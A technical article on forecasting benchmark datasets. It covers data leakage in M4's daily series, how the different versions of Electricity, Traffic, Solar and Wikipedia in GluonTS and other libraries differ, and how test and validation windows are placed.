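The organisers withheld the end of each series, and the series end on different dates. One might end in March 2015 and another in 2017. The training data of the second would then cover the days withheld from the first, which causes leakage if both series depend on the same underlying quantity. A team at the University of Tartu discovered this leakage by accident.

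*Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020) describes how 24 students and their instructor forecast M4's 4,227 daily series. They call one of their methods the correlator.

1. Take the last 14 known values of the series to be forecast, here called A.
2. Compare them with every stretch of 14 values in all the daily series that has at least 14 further values after it, and pick the stretch with the highest correlation. Call the series it comes from B.
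3. Use the 14 values that follow in B as the forecast for A, after adjusting them to A's level and spread.
4. Keep the forecast only if the correlation is at least 0.9999 and the forecast does not vary much more than A's last 14 values did. If it varies too much, try the next best match.

For step 3, each value x from B becomes

mean(A) + (x − mean(B)) × sd(A) / sd(B),

where the means and standard deviations are those of the two matching stretches. If A averages 100 with a standard deviation of 4, B averages 20 with a standard deviation of 1, and B's next value is 22, the forecast for A is 100 + 2 × 4 = 108.

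Where the correlator found no match, the team used the median of five ordinary forecasting methods. They evaluated the results with the competition's score for point forecasts, the overall weighted average (OWA). The OWA divides a method's error by that of a naive forecast on each of two error measures, then averages the two ratios. A value of 1 means the method is no better than the naive forecast, which for daily data repeats the last known value.

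| Forecasts for all 4,227 daily series | OWA |
|---|---|
| Five ordinary methods, no correlator | 0.995 |
| The team's actual submission | 0.930 |
| With correlator, threshold 0.9999 | 0.903 |
| The same, using only past data | 0.917 |
| With correlator, threshold 0.999 | 0.863 |
| The same, using only past data | 0.895 |

The ordinary methods hardly improve on repeating the last value. An average of three exponential smoothing methods, one of the competition's benchmarks, has an OWA of 0.979. Almost all the gain comes from the 518 series, 12.3 per cent of the total, for which the correlator found a match at the stricter threshold. On those series the OWA is 0.092, so the error is about one-eleventh of the naive forecast's. The submission did worse than the corrected method because of two programming errors, one of which restricted the correlator to the first 2,138 series.

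No legitimate forecasting method should be this accurate on daily economic data, so Ingel and colleagues examined the matches more closely. They shifted whole series in time against each other, computed the correlation over the full overlap, and found 1,083 series with a value of at least 0.995. Removing cases where a single large jump had produced the correlation left 1,004, almost a quarter of the daily series. Some of the overlaps are about 4,000 days long.

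| What matches | Series | OWA of a forecast from the match |
|---|---|---|
| The end of a series and its own beginning | 12 | 0.482 |
| The end of each of two series and the beginning of the other | 202 | 0.030 |
| Two series on the same dates | 23 | 0.202 |
| Two series on different dates | 767 | 0.166 |

Only the 23 cases in the third row are clearly the kind of leak described above, where one series reveals what happened to another on the same days. The 202 cases in the second row look as if someone had cut a series in two and swapped the halves. In another case, one series cut into three pieces and rearranged almost exactly matches a second series. The 767 cases in the last row are hard to explain by anything in the economy, because one quantity would have to repeat another's movements almost perfectly at a different time. The two series in one such pair have the same recorded start date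 but match only after a shift, which suggests that a start date is wrong.

Once the start dates were public, the team found that 26 per cent of the correlator's uses had drawn on data from the future. Forbidding this raises the OWA from 0.903 to 0.917 at the stricter threshold, so about 85 per cent of the gain over the ordinary methods remains. Ingel and colleagues conclude that faults in the data, such as duplicated or rearranged segments, probably explain the remaining gain, and trace them to the databases from which M4 took its series. However, the 26 per cent figure depends on the published dates. If many of those are wrong, as the team suspects, the true share could be higher or lower.

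The finding mainly concerns the daily series, which few probabilistic papers use. For the hourly series, the correlator found matches in 25 of 414 cases, or 6 per cent, and its OWA on those cases was 0.028. Ingel and colleagues did not sort these matches into types, so it is unclear how many are duplicates and how many involve future data. The effect on published hourly scores is probably small, because a typical global model does not search the other series for a match. It would have to memorise a stretch of one series during training and recognise its beginning in another to benefit from the leak. A large model could do this, and a method that retrieves similar stretches from the training data could also benefit, so tests of such methods on M4 should report scores with and without the matching series.

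### Wikipedia: 2,000 pages, day by day

Each series in the Wikipedia dataset records the number of daily views of one page. Gasthaus and colleagues first used these data in 2019, and the GluonTS copy, `wiki2000_nips`, is from the same year. The data run from January 2012 to March 2014, which is consistent with the series length of 792 days. Counting from 1 January 2012, the last day would be 2 March 2014.

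It is unclear how the 2,000 Wikipedia pages were chosen, since Amazon's dataset list gives no rule. The choice affects what the scores mean. If the dataset contains the most visited pages of the whole period, the selection used information from the test days and overrepresents pages that became popular late. If it contains only pages with a complete history, it excludes new pages, which are the hardest to forecast. A random sample of all Wikipedia pages would consist mostly of pages with very few visits.

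GluonTS also contains Wikipedia traffic data from a forecasting competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. These data are easy to confuse with `wiki2000_nips`. The Kaggle dataset is far larger, with about 145,000 series, and starts in July 2015, so the two datasets have no days in common. Many Kaggle series count only part of a page's traffic, such as visits from mobile devices or automated crawlers, so one article can appear several times. The Kaggle source does not distinguish a day without visits from a day without data. GluonTS therefore offers one version that keeps the missing values and another that fills them in, as well as a weekly version. All three have names beginning with `kaggle_web_traffic`, and scores on them cannot be compared with scores on `wiki2000_nips`.

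### Counts, spikes and two years of history

Page views are counts, so they are whole numbers and never negative. Daily counts vary more than they would if visitors came independently, because the same television programme or news report sends many people to a page at once. Independent visits at a steady rate would give a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A page averaging 1,000 views a day would then have a standard deviation of about 32, and nearly every day would fall between 900 and 1,100.

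Forecasters often use the negative binomial distribution for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and DeepAR offers it as an output distribution. The negative binomial's variance is μ + αμ², where μ is the mean and α is a parameter that the model estimates. With μ = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is 318, about ten times that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

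Even this does not cover a spike. Suppose a page about an actor gets 1,000 views on 99 days out of 100, and 50,000 on the day he wins an award. The mean is 1,490 and the standard deviation about 4,900. A normal distribution with these values assigns a 38 per cent probability to a negative number of views, and practically none to 50,000. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance avoids negative values, but its median is below ten views, although the page gets 1,000 on almost every day. Neither distribution can be narrow around 1,000 and still leave a small probability for 50,000.

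Spikes also distort DeepAR's scaling, because its scale factor depends on the average over the context window. With a context of 360 days, one spike of 50,000 raises the actor's average from 1,000 to 1,136, which is harmless. With a context of 30 days, the same spike raises the average to 2,633, so the scaled value for an ordinary day is unusually low. Shortening the context window on Wikipedia therefore affects the scaling as well as the amount of history the model receives.

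Scaling matters because a page about an obscure village may get a few views a day and one about a celebrity tens of thousands. Dividing each series by its average still leaves the less-viewed page much noisier. If daily views follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is 32 per cent of the mean for a page averaging 10 views a day and 1 per cent for one averaging 10,000. A global model therefore needs each page's original average to give its intervals the right width.

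Some peaks, such as those of a page about Christmas, are predictable in principle. But the 792 days cover January and February three times and every other month only twice. Two Decembers aren't enough to establish whether a page's views rise every year or rose twice for unrelated reasons. Events that recur less often appear at most once. The period includes one US presidential election and one Summer Olympics, both in 2012, and a page's peak during either looks the same in the data as a one-off spike.

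### Narrow daily cycles and long upper tails

The two datasets therefore test different abilities. On M4, the daily cycle carries most of the information. In AutoGluon's tutorial, repeating the last value of an hourly series gives an average error of 37 per cent on the validation data, while repeating the previous day's values gives 19 per cent. A good model starts from the cycle and predicts how far the next two days will depart from it. Its intervals should be narrow overall but wider at hours that vary more from day to day.

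A symmetric distribution may be good enough for a series like H1. In the first hour of AutoGluon's example forecast for H1, the median is 662, and the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, 529 and 795, are both 133 away from it. A symmetric forecast would be wrong for most Wikipedia pages, because views can rise by several thousand per cent but cannot fall by more than 100 per cent.

A forecast for a Wikipedia page should keep the centre of its distribution near the page's usual level and place the upper quantiles far above it, and further above it for a film star than for a chemical element. A page that has had spikes before is likely to have them again, but the date of the next one can almost never be predicted from its past values. Gasthaus and colleagues designed the model they tested on these data with such distributions in mind. Its network builds the quantile function from straight line segments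 instead of choosing the parameters of a normal or negative binomial distribution, so the segments near the top can be much steeper than those in the middle.

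## Why do papers that name the same dataset often use different data?

The GluonTS copies with names ending in `_nips` are one of several sets in use. Electricity, Traffic and Solar each have versions that differ in the number of series, their length or the measurement interval, but papers usually use the same short name for every version of a dataset. Two papers that report a CRPS for "Traffic" may have tested their models on data from different sensors and years.

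### Where the copies come from

The early deep-learning papers used their own hourly files, made from the UCI downloads, with 370 electricity clients and 963 road sensors. According to the documentation in Amazon's GluonTS code, several papers, including ones from 2015, 2017 and 2018, used these datasets "with different processing over time". Because of these differences, when Salinas and colleagues compared their copula model with the DeepGLO method in 2019, they ran a separate test on copies of Electricity and Traffic supplied by the DeepGLO team.

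Lai and colleagues prepared different files in 2017 to test their neural network, LSTNet, and published them online. Their version of Electricity has 321 clients. Their Traffic has 862 sensors and comes from a later period of PeMS, California's traffic measurement system. Their Solar has the usual 137 plants, but with a value every ten minutes.

The `_nips` copies come from the 2019 paper by Salinas and colleagues, and the suffix refers to the conference where the paper appeared. The paper gives the length of each dataset but explains the processing only for a sixth dataset of taxi rides, because earlier publications had used the others. Those publications had not all processed the data in the same way, so the exact origin of the copies is unclear.

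The Monash archive mostly repackages the LSTNet files. Its *Traffic Hourly Dataset* (2020) contains the 862 series of Lai and colleagues, and its *Electricity Weekly Dataset* (2020) aggregates their 321 hourly series to weekly values.

The long-horizon versions belong to a benchmark for forecasts of up to several hundred steps. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026), a critique of this benchmark, dates it to about 2021. Its Electricity and Traffic datasets have the same numbers of series and hours as the LSTNet files. Papers that use the benchmark mostly score point forecasts, but some now score probabilistic ones. For example, *StaTS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a diffusion model on it, whereas Kollovieh and colleagues tested theirs on the `_nips` copies.

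| Dataset | Version | Series | Spacing | Steps | Period | Scale of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Salinas and colleagues' description | 370 | 1 hour | 5,790 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Electricity | `electricity_nips` | 370 | 1 hour | 5,833 | About eight months, dates unclear | Not stated |
| Electricity | LSTNet, Monash (hourly), long-horizon | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 2012 to 2014 | Sources disagree |
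| Traffic | Salinas and colleagues' description | 963 | 1 hour | 10,413 | Within January 2008 to March 2009 | 0 to 1 |
| Traffic | `traffic_nips` | 963 | 1 hour | 4,001 | Probably January to June 2008 | 0 to 1 |
| Traffic | LSTNet, Monash, long-horizon | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 2015 to 2016 | 0 to 1 |
| Solar | Salinas and colleagues' description, `solar_nips` | 137 | 1 hour | 7,009 | Within 2006 | Not stated |
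| Solar | LSTNet, Monash, long-horizon | 137 | 10 minutes | 52,560 | 2006 | Not stated |

The step counts for the versions with 370 clients, 963 sensors or hourly solar values cover only the training data, while those for the other versions cover the whole series, including the test period.

### One library, several versions

GluonTS contains three of these families side by side:

| Name in GluonTS | Origin |
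|---|---|
| `electricity`, `traffic`, `solar-energy` | LSTNet files |
| `electricity_nips`, `traffic_nips`, `solar_nips` | Salinas and colleagues |
| `electricity_hourly`, `electricity_weekly`, `solar_10_minutes`, `solar_weekly` | Monash archive |

"Electricity from GluonTS" can therefore mean any of four datasets. Wikipedia has a similar problem, because the library offers `wiki-rolling_nips`, `wiki2000_nips` and the Kaggle data. M4 is less ambiguous, because all its GluonTS versions come from the competition's files and each version's name includes the frequency.

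*Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* (Zheng and Sun, 2024) takes its data from GluonTS and calls two of the datasets "electricity" and "traffic", without the `_nips` suffix. In GluonTS, those names load the LSTNet files, but the paper lists 370 clients and 963 sensors, so it must have used the `_nips` copies. Anyone who loads `electricity` to repeat the experiment gets 321 clients and no error message.

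The same library call can also produce different data on two computers. GluonTS saves a dataset to disk the first time a user loads it. It then reuses those files, even if the user requests a different horizon, unless the user tells it to regenerate them. A researcher who first loads `electricity_hourly` with a horizon of 48 hours and then requests 24 still gets the files for 48, while a colleague with no saved copy gets the files for 24. Saved files also don't reflect later corrections to the library's processing code.

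Other collections also include more than one version of the same dataset. One on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, has both `electricity_15min` and `monash_electricity_hourly`, and both `solar` and `solar_1h`.

### How the versions change the task

The LSTNet version of Electricity omits 2011 and keeps only clients that were active from 2012 to 2014. This should remove many of the false zeros from before a client's contract began. However, the exact rule is hard to reconstruct. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Electricity Load Diagrams* describes a version made by applying the rule to the UCI data, which has 320 clients instead of 321.

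The LSTNet files also cover three years, so each season occurs more than once before the test period. The training data in `electricity_nips` cover only 243 days. A method that learns yearly patterns could therefore have an advantage on the LSTNet version but not on the shorter one.

The scale of the hourly values is uncertain. In the PyTorch Timeseries software library, *Source code for torch_timeseries.dataset.Electricity* describes the 321 series as converted to hourly consumption, which would mean kilowatt-hours. According to the Hugging Face card, users should divide its hourly values by four to get kilowatt-hours, which would make those values sums of four quarter-hour readings in kilowatts. That instruction may be left over from Trindade's description of the quarter-hour data. The normalised CRPS does not depend on the scale, but Tomar and colleagues define CRPS without dividing by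 the size of the observations, and they also report the average width of the prediction intervals. In the original units, both measures would be four times as large for sums as for averages.

The two Traffic datasets differ even more, because they have no hours in common. The newer one has 17,544 steps, one for each hour of 2015 and 2016, so a lag of 168 steps always points to the same hour one week earlier. It includes the public holidays that Cuturi left out of the older dataset. Long-horizon papers test on the last fifth of the data, which contains Thanksgiving and Christmas 2016, when a forecast based on ordinary working days will be too high at rush hour.

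Sensor quality may also differ. Cuturi selected sensors that worked consistently, whereas *Source code for tsl.datasets.mts_benchmarks*, from the Torch Spatiotemporal software library, lists 0.9 per cent of the values in the 862-sensor version as missing. A model's score on one Traffic dataset is therefore only indirect evidence of its score on the other.

Solar always has 137 series, so the number of series does not identify the version. The spacing does, and it changes the meaning of every setting that counts steps:

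| Setting | Hourly data | Ten-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 24 steps | 1 day | 4 hours |
| Horizon of 192 steps | 8 days | 32 hours |
| Context window or lag of 168 steps | 1 week | 28 hours |

Zhang and colleagues use a context window of 168 steps and a horizon of 192 steps for Solar, Electricity and Traffic. On Electricity and Traffic, where each step is an hour, their model uses one week of data to forecast the next eight days. On Solar, where each step is ten minutes, it uses 28 hours of data to forecast the next 32 hours. The ten-minute values also retain more of the simulation's random variation within each hour, which no model can predict.

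### Descriptions that do not fit the data

Papers often describe a dataset from one family but use data from another. Kollovieh and colleagues list `traffic_nips` with 963 series in their dataset table, but their text dates the data to 2015 and 2016 and links to the Monash record with 862 sensors. This mismatch doesn't affect their scores, because the code loaded the older, 963-series data. But a reader who follows the link will download a different dataset and fail to reproduce the scores.

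Tomar and colleagues later repeat this error, describing Traffic as measurements from 963 sensors between 2015 and 2016. But their dataset table lists 4,001 training hours, which is the length of `traffic_nips`, and links to Cuturi's UCI page, where the data end in March 2009. They also give Electricity's dates as 2012 to 2014, which fits the 321-client version, but list 370 clients and 5,833 training hours.

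Readers can find many of these mismatches by checking whether an hourly series has 24 steps for each day of its stated period. Zheng and Sun date Electricity from January 2012 to June 2014. That period has 912 days, or 21,888 hours, but they list only 5,857 hours, or about 244 days. Their dates for Traffic, January to June 2008, fit much better with the 4,025 hours they list, or about 168 days. If the series starts on 2 January and skips the days that Cuturi removed, it ends around 21 June.

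Zheng and Sun report exactly 24 more hours of data than Kollovieh and colleagues for each of Solar, Electricity and Traffic. This is probably because Kollovieh and colleagues count only the training data, while Zheng and Sun add one forecast horizon. Differences of this size therefore don't indicate a different version of the data. Both papers list 792 days for Wikipedia, so at least one of them doesn't count consistently across datasets.

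The 2019 paper and the released data differ more seriously in the length of Traffic. Salinas and colleagues list 10,413 hours for training, about 434 days, but the released copy has 4,001, or 38 per cent of that. If the days are in calendar order and both versions start in January 2008, the test days also differ, because the longer version leaves only the last week of March 2009 for testing, while tests on the released copy fall in June 2008. The training lengths for Electricity differ by only 43 hours (5,790 against 5,833), and those for Solar are the same.

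Descriptions of the newer Traffic dataset also contain errors. Torch Spatiotemporal says it covers "48 months (2015-2016)", although two years have 24 months. PyTorch Timeseries' *Source code for torch_timeseries.dataset.Traffic* repeats the phrase, so both libraries probably copied it from an earlier description. Saqur and colleagues plot the long-horizon version on dates from about the middle of 2016 to the middle of 2018. Bergmeir, one of the co-authors, also helped compile the Monash archive, which gives the years as 2015 and 2016. The dataset's 17,544 hourly steps match the archive's dates, because 2016 was a leap year. Two full years starting in mid-2016 contain no leap day and have 24 fewer hours.

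Wrong dates in a data file can change the scores, unlike wrong dates in a paper's text. If a program calculates calendar features from dates that are a year and a half late, it treats a January reading as a July one and gets the weekday wrong unless the shift is a whole number of weeks. A wrong frequency label is just as harmful. PyTorch Timeseries labels its 26,304 hourly Electricity values as minute data. A program that builds time stamps from this label would spread three years of readings over only 18 days, and the daily cycle would appear to repeat every 24 minutes.

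Descriptions of the clients vary too. Zheng and Sun call them households, although the clients include factories and hotels, and the Hugging Face card uses both "clients" and "substations". A reader who believes the series are households might conclude that a model is ready to forecast the demand of private homes, but the data can't establish that.

### One model, two sets of scores

Salinas and colleagues reimplemented their copula model in GluonTS and published the new version. They report results for both implementations, each averaged over three training runs, with standard errors after the ± sign.

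| Dataset | CRPS, original code | CRPS, GluonTS code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0.371 ± 0.022 | 0.416 ± 0.007 | +12% |
| Electricity | 0.056 ± 0.002 | 0.054 ± 0.000 | −4% |
| Traffic | 0.133 ± 0.001 | 0.106 ± 0.002 | −20% |
| Wikipedia | 0.236 ± 0.000 | 0.244 ± 0.003 | +3% |

Salinas and colleagues describe the two implementations as performing similarly. That is fair for Electricity and Wikipedia, but the differences on Traffic and Solar are large enough to alter a ranking. In the original comparison, the copula model came first on Traffic with 0.133, and a simpler variant came second with 0.140. The copula model's score differs by 0.027 between implementations, almost four times that lead. On Solar, it originally came first with 0.371, and the next two models scored 0.384 and 0.415. Its GluonTS score of 0.416 would have put it third. A later paper that copies the model's score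 as a baseline can therefore make its own method look better or worse, depending on which column it uses.

Part of the change must come from the code. The original version trained on random groups of 20 series, and the new one uses groups of 2. Salinas and colleagues also removed the derivatives of each series' estimated distribution from the method because they had not improved the results. Rewriting a program from scratch usually introduces other small differences that nobody lists.

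The data may have changed as well. The paper gives 10,413 training hours for Traffic, but the released copy has 4,001. The results for the new implementation were reported without specifying which of the two it used. The improvement from 0.133 to 0.106 could therefore come from the new code, different training and test days, or both.

On Solar, the score rose by 12 per cent even though the stated length is 7,009 hours in both the paper and the released copy. New code and chance can apparently cause a change of this size, though files of equal length may still contain different data.

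DeepAR's scores suggest that the difference comes from the data. Salinas and colleagues reported a CRPS of 0.147 for DeepAR on Traffic in 2019, while Kollovieh and colleagues report 0.099 on `traffic_nips`. Its scores on Solar are nearly equal, at 0.379 and 0.389. Two different models improved markedly on Traffic, as one would expect if the test days in the released copy were easier. However, DeepAR's code and settings also differ between the two papers, and its score on Electricity improved from 0.063 to 0.054 even though the length of that dataset barely changed.

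Separating the effects of the code and the data would take four sets of runs, with the old and the new code each tested on the long and the short version of Traffic. Comparing runs that differ in only one of the two would measure its effect. Anyone can do half of these runs today by rebuilding the long version from Cuturi's files, restoring the order of the days, and running the published GluonTS code on both versions.

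### What a paper must state about its data

A dataset's name and a citation are not enough, because papers cite the same original source for different versions. To identify its data, a paper needs to give:

- the exact name under which its code loads the dataset, such as `traffic_nips`, and the version of the library;
- the number of series, and the rule for leaving any out;
- the spacing of the values and, if they are aggregated, whether they are sums or averages and in what unit;
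- the first and last time stamp, taken from the file and not from an earlier paper;
- the number of steps, separately for the training data and the whole series;
- any missing days, and any scaling that remains in the values when the score is computed;
- a checksum of the data file.

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If two files differ by even one character, their checksums almost certainly differ, so two groups can confirm that they have the same data without exchanging the files. Monash University's record for Traffic includes a checksum and a version number. GluonTS users can calculate a checksum from the files the library saves to disk.

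One sentence can give the main details of the newer Traffic dataset: version 3 of the Monash file contains occupancy values between 0 and 1 from 862 sensors, each with 17,544 hourly values from 1 January 2015 to 31 December 2016. The published descriptions of `electricity_nips` do not establish which eight months the training data cover, so nobody can yet write an equally complete sentence from them.

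## How are training and test data separated, and which days are tested?

In the GluonTS copies of the five datasets, models train on all data before a cut-off time and are tested on windows after it.

### One model, seven forecasts

On Electricity, the evaluation works like this:

1. A researcher trains one global model on the histories of all 370 clients up to the cut-off.
2. The model receives each client's values up to the cut-off and forecasts the next 24 hours.
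3. The program scores these forecasts against the recorded values.
4. It appends the 24 recorded values to each client's history, and the same model forecasts the following 24 hours.
5. This continues until there are seven forecasts per client, and the program averages the scores.

This procedure is called rolling evaluation. Only the model's input changes between windows, not its parameters. Using recorded values from an earlier test window as input is not leakage, because a forecaster working on Wednesday would know what happened on Tuesday.

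The DeepAR paper trained one model per dataset and did not retrain it between windows. Training and evaluation took seven hours on Electricity, so retraining for each window could have taken about two days. The lack of retraining matters less on Solar, Electricity and Traffic, where the parameters are at most six days old when the last window begins. On Wikipedia they can be 120 days old, and anyone using these forecasts in practice would probably have retrained the model in the meantime.

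Each test entry covers a whole horizon, so the number of scored values is much larger:

| Dataset | Series × windows | Test entries | Steps per window | Scored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 137 × 7 | 959 | 24 | 23,016 |
| Electricity | 370 × 7 | 2,590 | 24 | 62,160 |
| Traffic | 963 × 7 | 6,741 | 24 | 161,784 |
| M4 (hourly) | 414 × 1 | 414 | 48 | 19,872 |
| Wikipedia | 2,000 × 5 | 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 |

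The last column makes the test sets look larger than they are. For example, all 161,784 Traffic values come from the same seven days, or fewer under another reading of the protocol.

### Do the windows overlap?

In the procedure above, each window starts where the previous one ended, so seven windows cover 168 hours. In their copula paper, Salinas and colleagues state only that the forecasts start at equally spaced times after the last training point, without giving the spacing. They probably also placed the windows end to end, judging by their taxi dataset. Its test set is one month of half-hourly data, or 1,488 steps, and they use 57 windows of 24 steps each "in order to cover the full test set". Placed end to end, these windows cover 1,368 steps, or 92 per cent of the month. If they started one step apart, they would cover only 80 steps, less than two days.

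The example on the GluonTS project page by Alexandrov and colleagues is also consistent with test windows placed end to end, since it withholds the last 36 months of a series and tests on three 12-month windows.

Zheng and Sun interpret the protocol differently. They calculate the test span for Traffic as 24 + 7 − 1 = 30 hours, with seven 24-hour windows that start one hour apart. Each window therefore shares 23 hours with the previous one.

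| | Windows end to end | Windows one step apart |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, Electricity, Traffic (7 windows of 24 hours) | 168 hours | 30 hours |
| Wikipedia (5 windows of 30 days) | 150 days | 34 days |

Both versions produce 168 scored values per hourly series, so readers can't tell from the size of the test set which one a paper used. But in the overlapping version, the 18 hours in the middle of the span appear in all seven windows and supply 126 of the 168 values. If clouds over Alabama cause forecast errors during those hours, the errors are counted seven times. A span of 30 hours also can't include both a full working day and a full weekend day, so it barely tests whether a model can forecast both kinds of day.

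When windows are placed end to end and each is exactly one day long, each hour of the day always falls at the same step of the forecast. If forecasts start at 1 a.m., the value for 6 p.m. is always the 18th step. A larger error at 6 p.m. could mean that evenings are hard to predict or that errors grow at later steps, and there is no way to tell which from these data. Overlapping windows vary the step for a given hour, but only by six hours.

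Zheng and Sun also list seven windows for M4, which has only one in the standard set-up. Their formula gives a test span of 54 hours for a 48-hour horizon, six hours more than the competition's organisers withheld. Their M4 scores therefore cover a different set of forecasts from the scores of Kollovieh and colleagues, who list 414 test entries.

### One week in October, one in September, one in June

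The dataset list in Amazon's GluonTS code contains no start dates, so the test days have to be worked out from the series lengths and the dates in papers. The following estimates assume windows placed end to end.

**Solar.** The training data cover 7,009 hours, or 292 days and one hour. If the series starts at midnight on 1 January 2006, they end at 1 a.m. on 20 October, and the seven test windows run until 27 October. The length supports this start date, because 7,009 is one more than 80 per cent of the year's 8,760 hours. Someone probably cut the year at 80 per cent and included the value at the boundary.

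The test therefore uses a single autumn week to represent the whole year, so it includes no summer thunderstorms or short December days. Neighbouring plants share their weather, so nearly all 959 test entries would be easy to forecast in a mostly clear week and hard in an unsettled one. The benchmark does not use the remaining 66 days of 2006, although the source data include them.

**Electricity.** Descriptions of `electricity_nips` disagree on its dates. In the DeepAR paper, Salinas and colleagues trained on data from 1 January to 1 September 2014, which is 243 days, or 5,832 hours. The GluonTS copy has 5,833 hours, again as one would expect if the cut included the value at the boundary. The copy therefore very probably covers the same eight months, with test windows running from Monday 1 September to Monday 8 September 2014.

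The training data include the false zeros from the March clock change, but no clock change falls in the test week. The copy leaves out the years before 2014, so clients who joined before then have no false zeros from the time before their contracts. The test week is in early September, when Portuguese schools are still on summer holiday, so the benchmark does not test forecasts of a school's consumption during term.

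**Traffic.** The 4,001 training hours are 166 days and 17 hours. If they run without gaps from midnight on 1 January 2008, they end at 5 p.m. on 15 June. This is close to the cutoff in the DeepAR paper, where Salinas and colleagues used all data before 15 June. But Cuturi's source data have gaps. If he removed the US federal holidays, the data start on 2 January and skip four more days before the middle of June, so the 4,001 hours end at 5 p.m. on Friday 20 June and the test windows run until Friday 27 June.

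With correct dates, the data contain only 3,864 hours before 15 June. The length of the GluonTS copy therefore suggests that whoever made the cut counted forward from 1 January and ignored the gaps. If the time stamps in the file follow the same count, they label Friday 20 June as Sunday 15 June. A model can learn the shifted labels, but only the days after Memorial Day, about three and a half weeks of training data, have the same shift as the test week. All this assumes that the file is in calendar order, which is uncertain.

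If the first row is midnight, every forecast for Traffic starts at 5 p.m., in the middle of the evening rush hour. The model's input includes the beginning of that rush hour, and the first few steps of the forecast cover the rest. The morning rush hour comes about 15 steps into the forecast.

**M4.** Each series has one test window, the 48 hours that the organisers withheld, on dates that differ between series. According to the published time stamps, the test window for series H414 runs from noon on Tuesday 6 June 2017 to noon on Thursday 8 June. For H1, the window starts in February 2015 if the series begins on 7 January, and in late July or August if it begins on 1 July. The placeholder dates in GluonTS put all the windows in January or February 1750.

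The spread of test dates in M4 is an advantage over the other datasets, because one unusual week cannot affect every series. The advantage is smaller than it would be with 414 distinct series, since some of the M4 series are near-copies of others. Each series is also tested on only two days, so the score for H414 contains no information about weekends.

**Wikipedia.** The test period is uncertain because the published length of 792 days, counted from 1 January 2012, may or may not include the test data. If it covers only the training data, as the copula paper by Salinas and colleagues indicates, the five test windows run from 3 March to 30 July 2014. If it also includes the test data, as Zheng and Sun's dates suggest, the training data end on 3 October 2013 and the windows run from the next day to 2 March 2014.

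The earlier period includes Christmas and the Winter Olympics in Sochi, and the later one includes the football World Cup in Brazil, so views would spike on different pages in each. A user can tell which period is tested from the longest test entry, which should have 942 values if the training data have 792, and 792 values if they have 642.

### The same client in another week

Other copies of the same source data have the same number of test windows, but on different days. Hugging Face hosts two versions of Electricity, both with seven 24-hour windows. In the version with all 370 clients, the windows cover the last 168 hours of the source data. The version with 320 clients uses the first 60 per cent of the period from 2012 to 2014 for training and the next 20 per cent for validation. Its file sizes show that the seven test windows come directly after the validation period. A test entry is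 on average 96 hours longer than a validation entry, and 96 is the mean of 24, 48, 72 and so on up to 168.

| Copy of Electricity | Test entries | Training data end | Test windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `electricity_nips` | 2,590 | 1 September 2014 | 1 to 8 September 2014 |
| Hugging Face, 370 clients | 2,590 | 23 December 2014 | 25 to 31 December 2014 |
| Hugging Face, 320 clients | 2,240 | 19 October 2013 | 26 May to 2 June 2014 |

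The copies in the top two rows have the same clients, horizon and number of test entries. But a model tested on the second must forecast the week between Christmas and New Year, when offices and schools are closed and many factories stop. It also has nearly four years of training data for the oldest clients, instead of eight months. In the third copy, the training data ends seven months before the test begins, so a model will be seven months out of date unless the user retrains it with the validation data included.

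### Where do validation data come from?

Before the final test, researchers have to choose settings such as network size, learning rate and when to stop training. For this they need validation data, which are in neither the training set nor the test set. The GluonTS copies of the datasets don't include a validation set, so each group has to make its own, and their methods differ.

In the DeepAR paper, Salinas and colleagues divided the data before the cut-off into two parts. They trained each candidate network on 90 per cent and chose the one that gave the highest probability to the remaining 10 per cent. They acknowledge that the two parts contain different slices of the series, but that these slices can cover the same times. A slice on Electricity has 168 hours of context and 24 hours to forecast, so two slices that start an hour apart share 191 of their 192 hours. A network that has memorised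 one will do well on the other, so the procedure may favour networks that are too large. They say this would make their test scores worse rather than better.

For the copula paper, Salinas and colleagues tried 12 settings of one baseline network on Electricity and Exchange. They chose the setting with the best average rank by CRPS and used it for all variants of their recurrent models. They don't say whether they computed this CRPS on the test windows. If they did, the scores on Electricity could be slightly too good, but Solar, Traffic and Wikipedia weren't used to choose the setting.

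Zheng and Sun set aside a validation period just before the test period and of the same length, which is 30 hours for the hourly datasets with a 24-hour horizon. They used it to choose among nine combinations of learning rate and network size, and to decide which state of the network to keep. The periods don't overlap, which avoids DeepAR's problem, but both choices depend on a little more than one day of data. If that day is a Sunday, the procedure favours settings that work well on Sundays. The Hugging Face version with 370 clients has a similar problem, because its validation window is Christmas Eve.

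Some groups may tune on the test windows instead, which makes the published score too good. Suppose a group tries nine settings that would do equally well over many years. In any one test week, each setting's score varies by chance, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The best of the nine will then score about 0.003 better than its long-run average. On Electricity, this is as large as the difference between the two published DeepAR scores. The effect grows with the number of settings. A group that tunes its own model on the test windows but runs the baselines with default settings therefore gives itself an advantage unrelated to the method.

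A better procedure is to withhold the last seven days before the cut-off, tune on seven windows there, and then retrain on all the training data with the chosen settings. For Solar, the validation week would be 13 to 20 October, when the sun's path is almost the same as in the test week but the weather is different. For Wikipedia, five validation windows would take 150 days from the training data, so researchers might prefer to use fewer.

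### The 7:1:2 split

Papers on the long-horizon benchmark usually train on the first 70 per cent of each dataset's time steps, validate on the next 10 per cent and test on the last 20 per cent. The dates of each part therefore depend on the period the dataset covers.

| Long-horizon dataset | Validation period | Test period | Test days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (321 clients) | 6 February to 26 May 2014 | 26 May to 31 December 2014 | 219 |
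| Traffic (862 sensors) | 26 May to 7 August 2016 | 7 August to 31 December 2016 | 146 |
| Solar (ten-minute values) | 13 September to 20 October 2006 | 20 October to 31 December 2006 | 73 |

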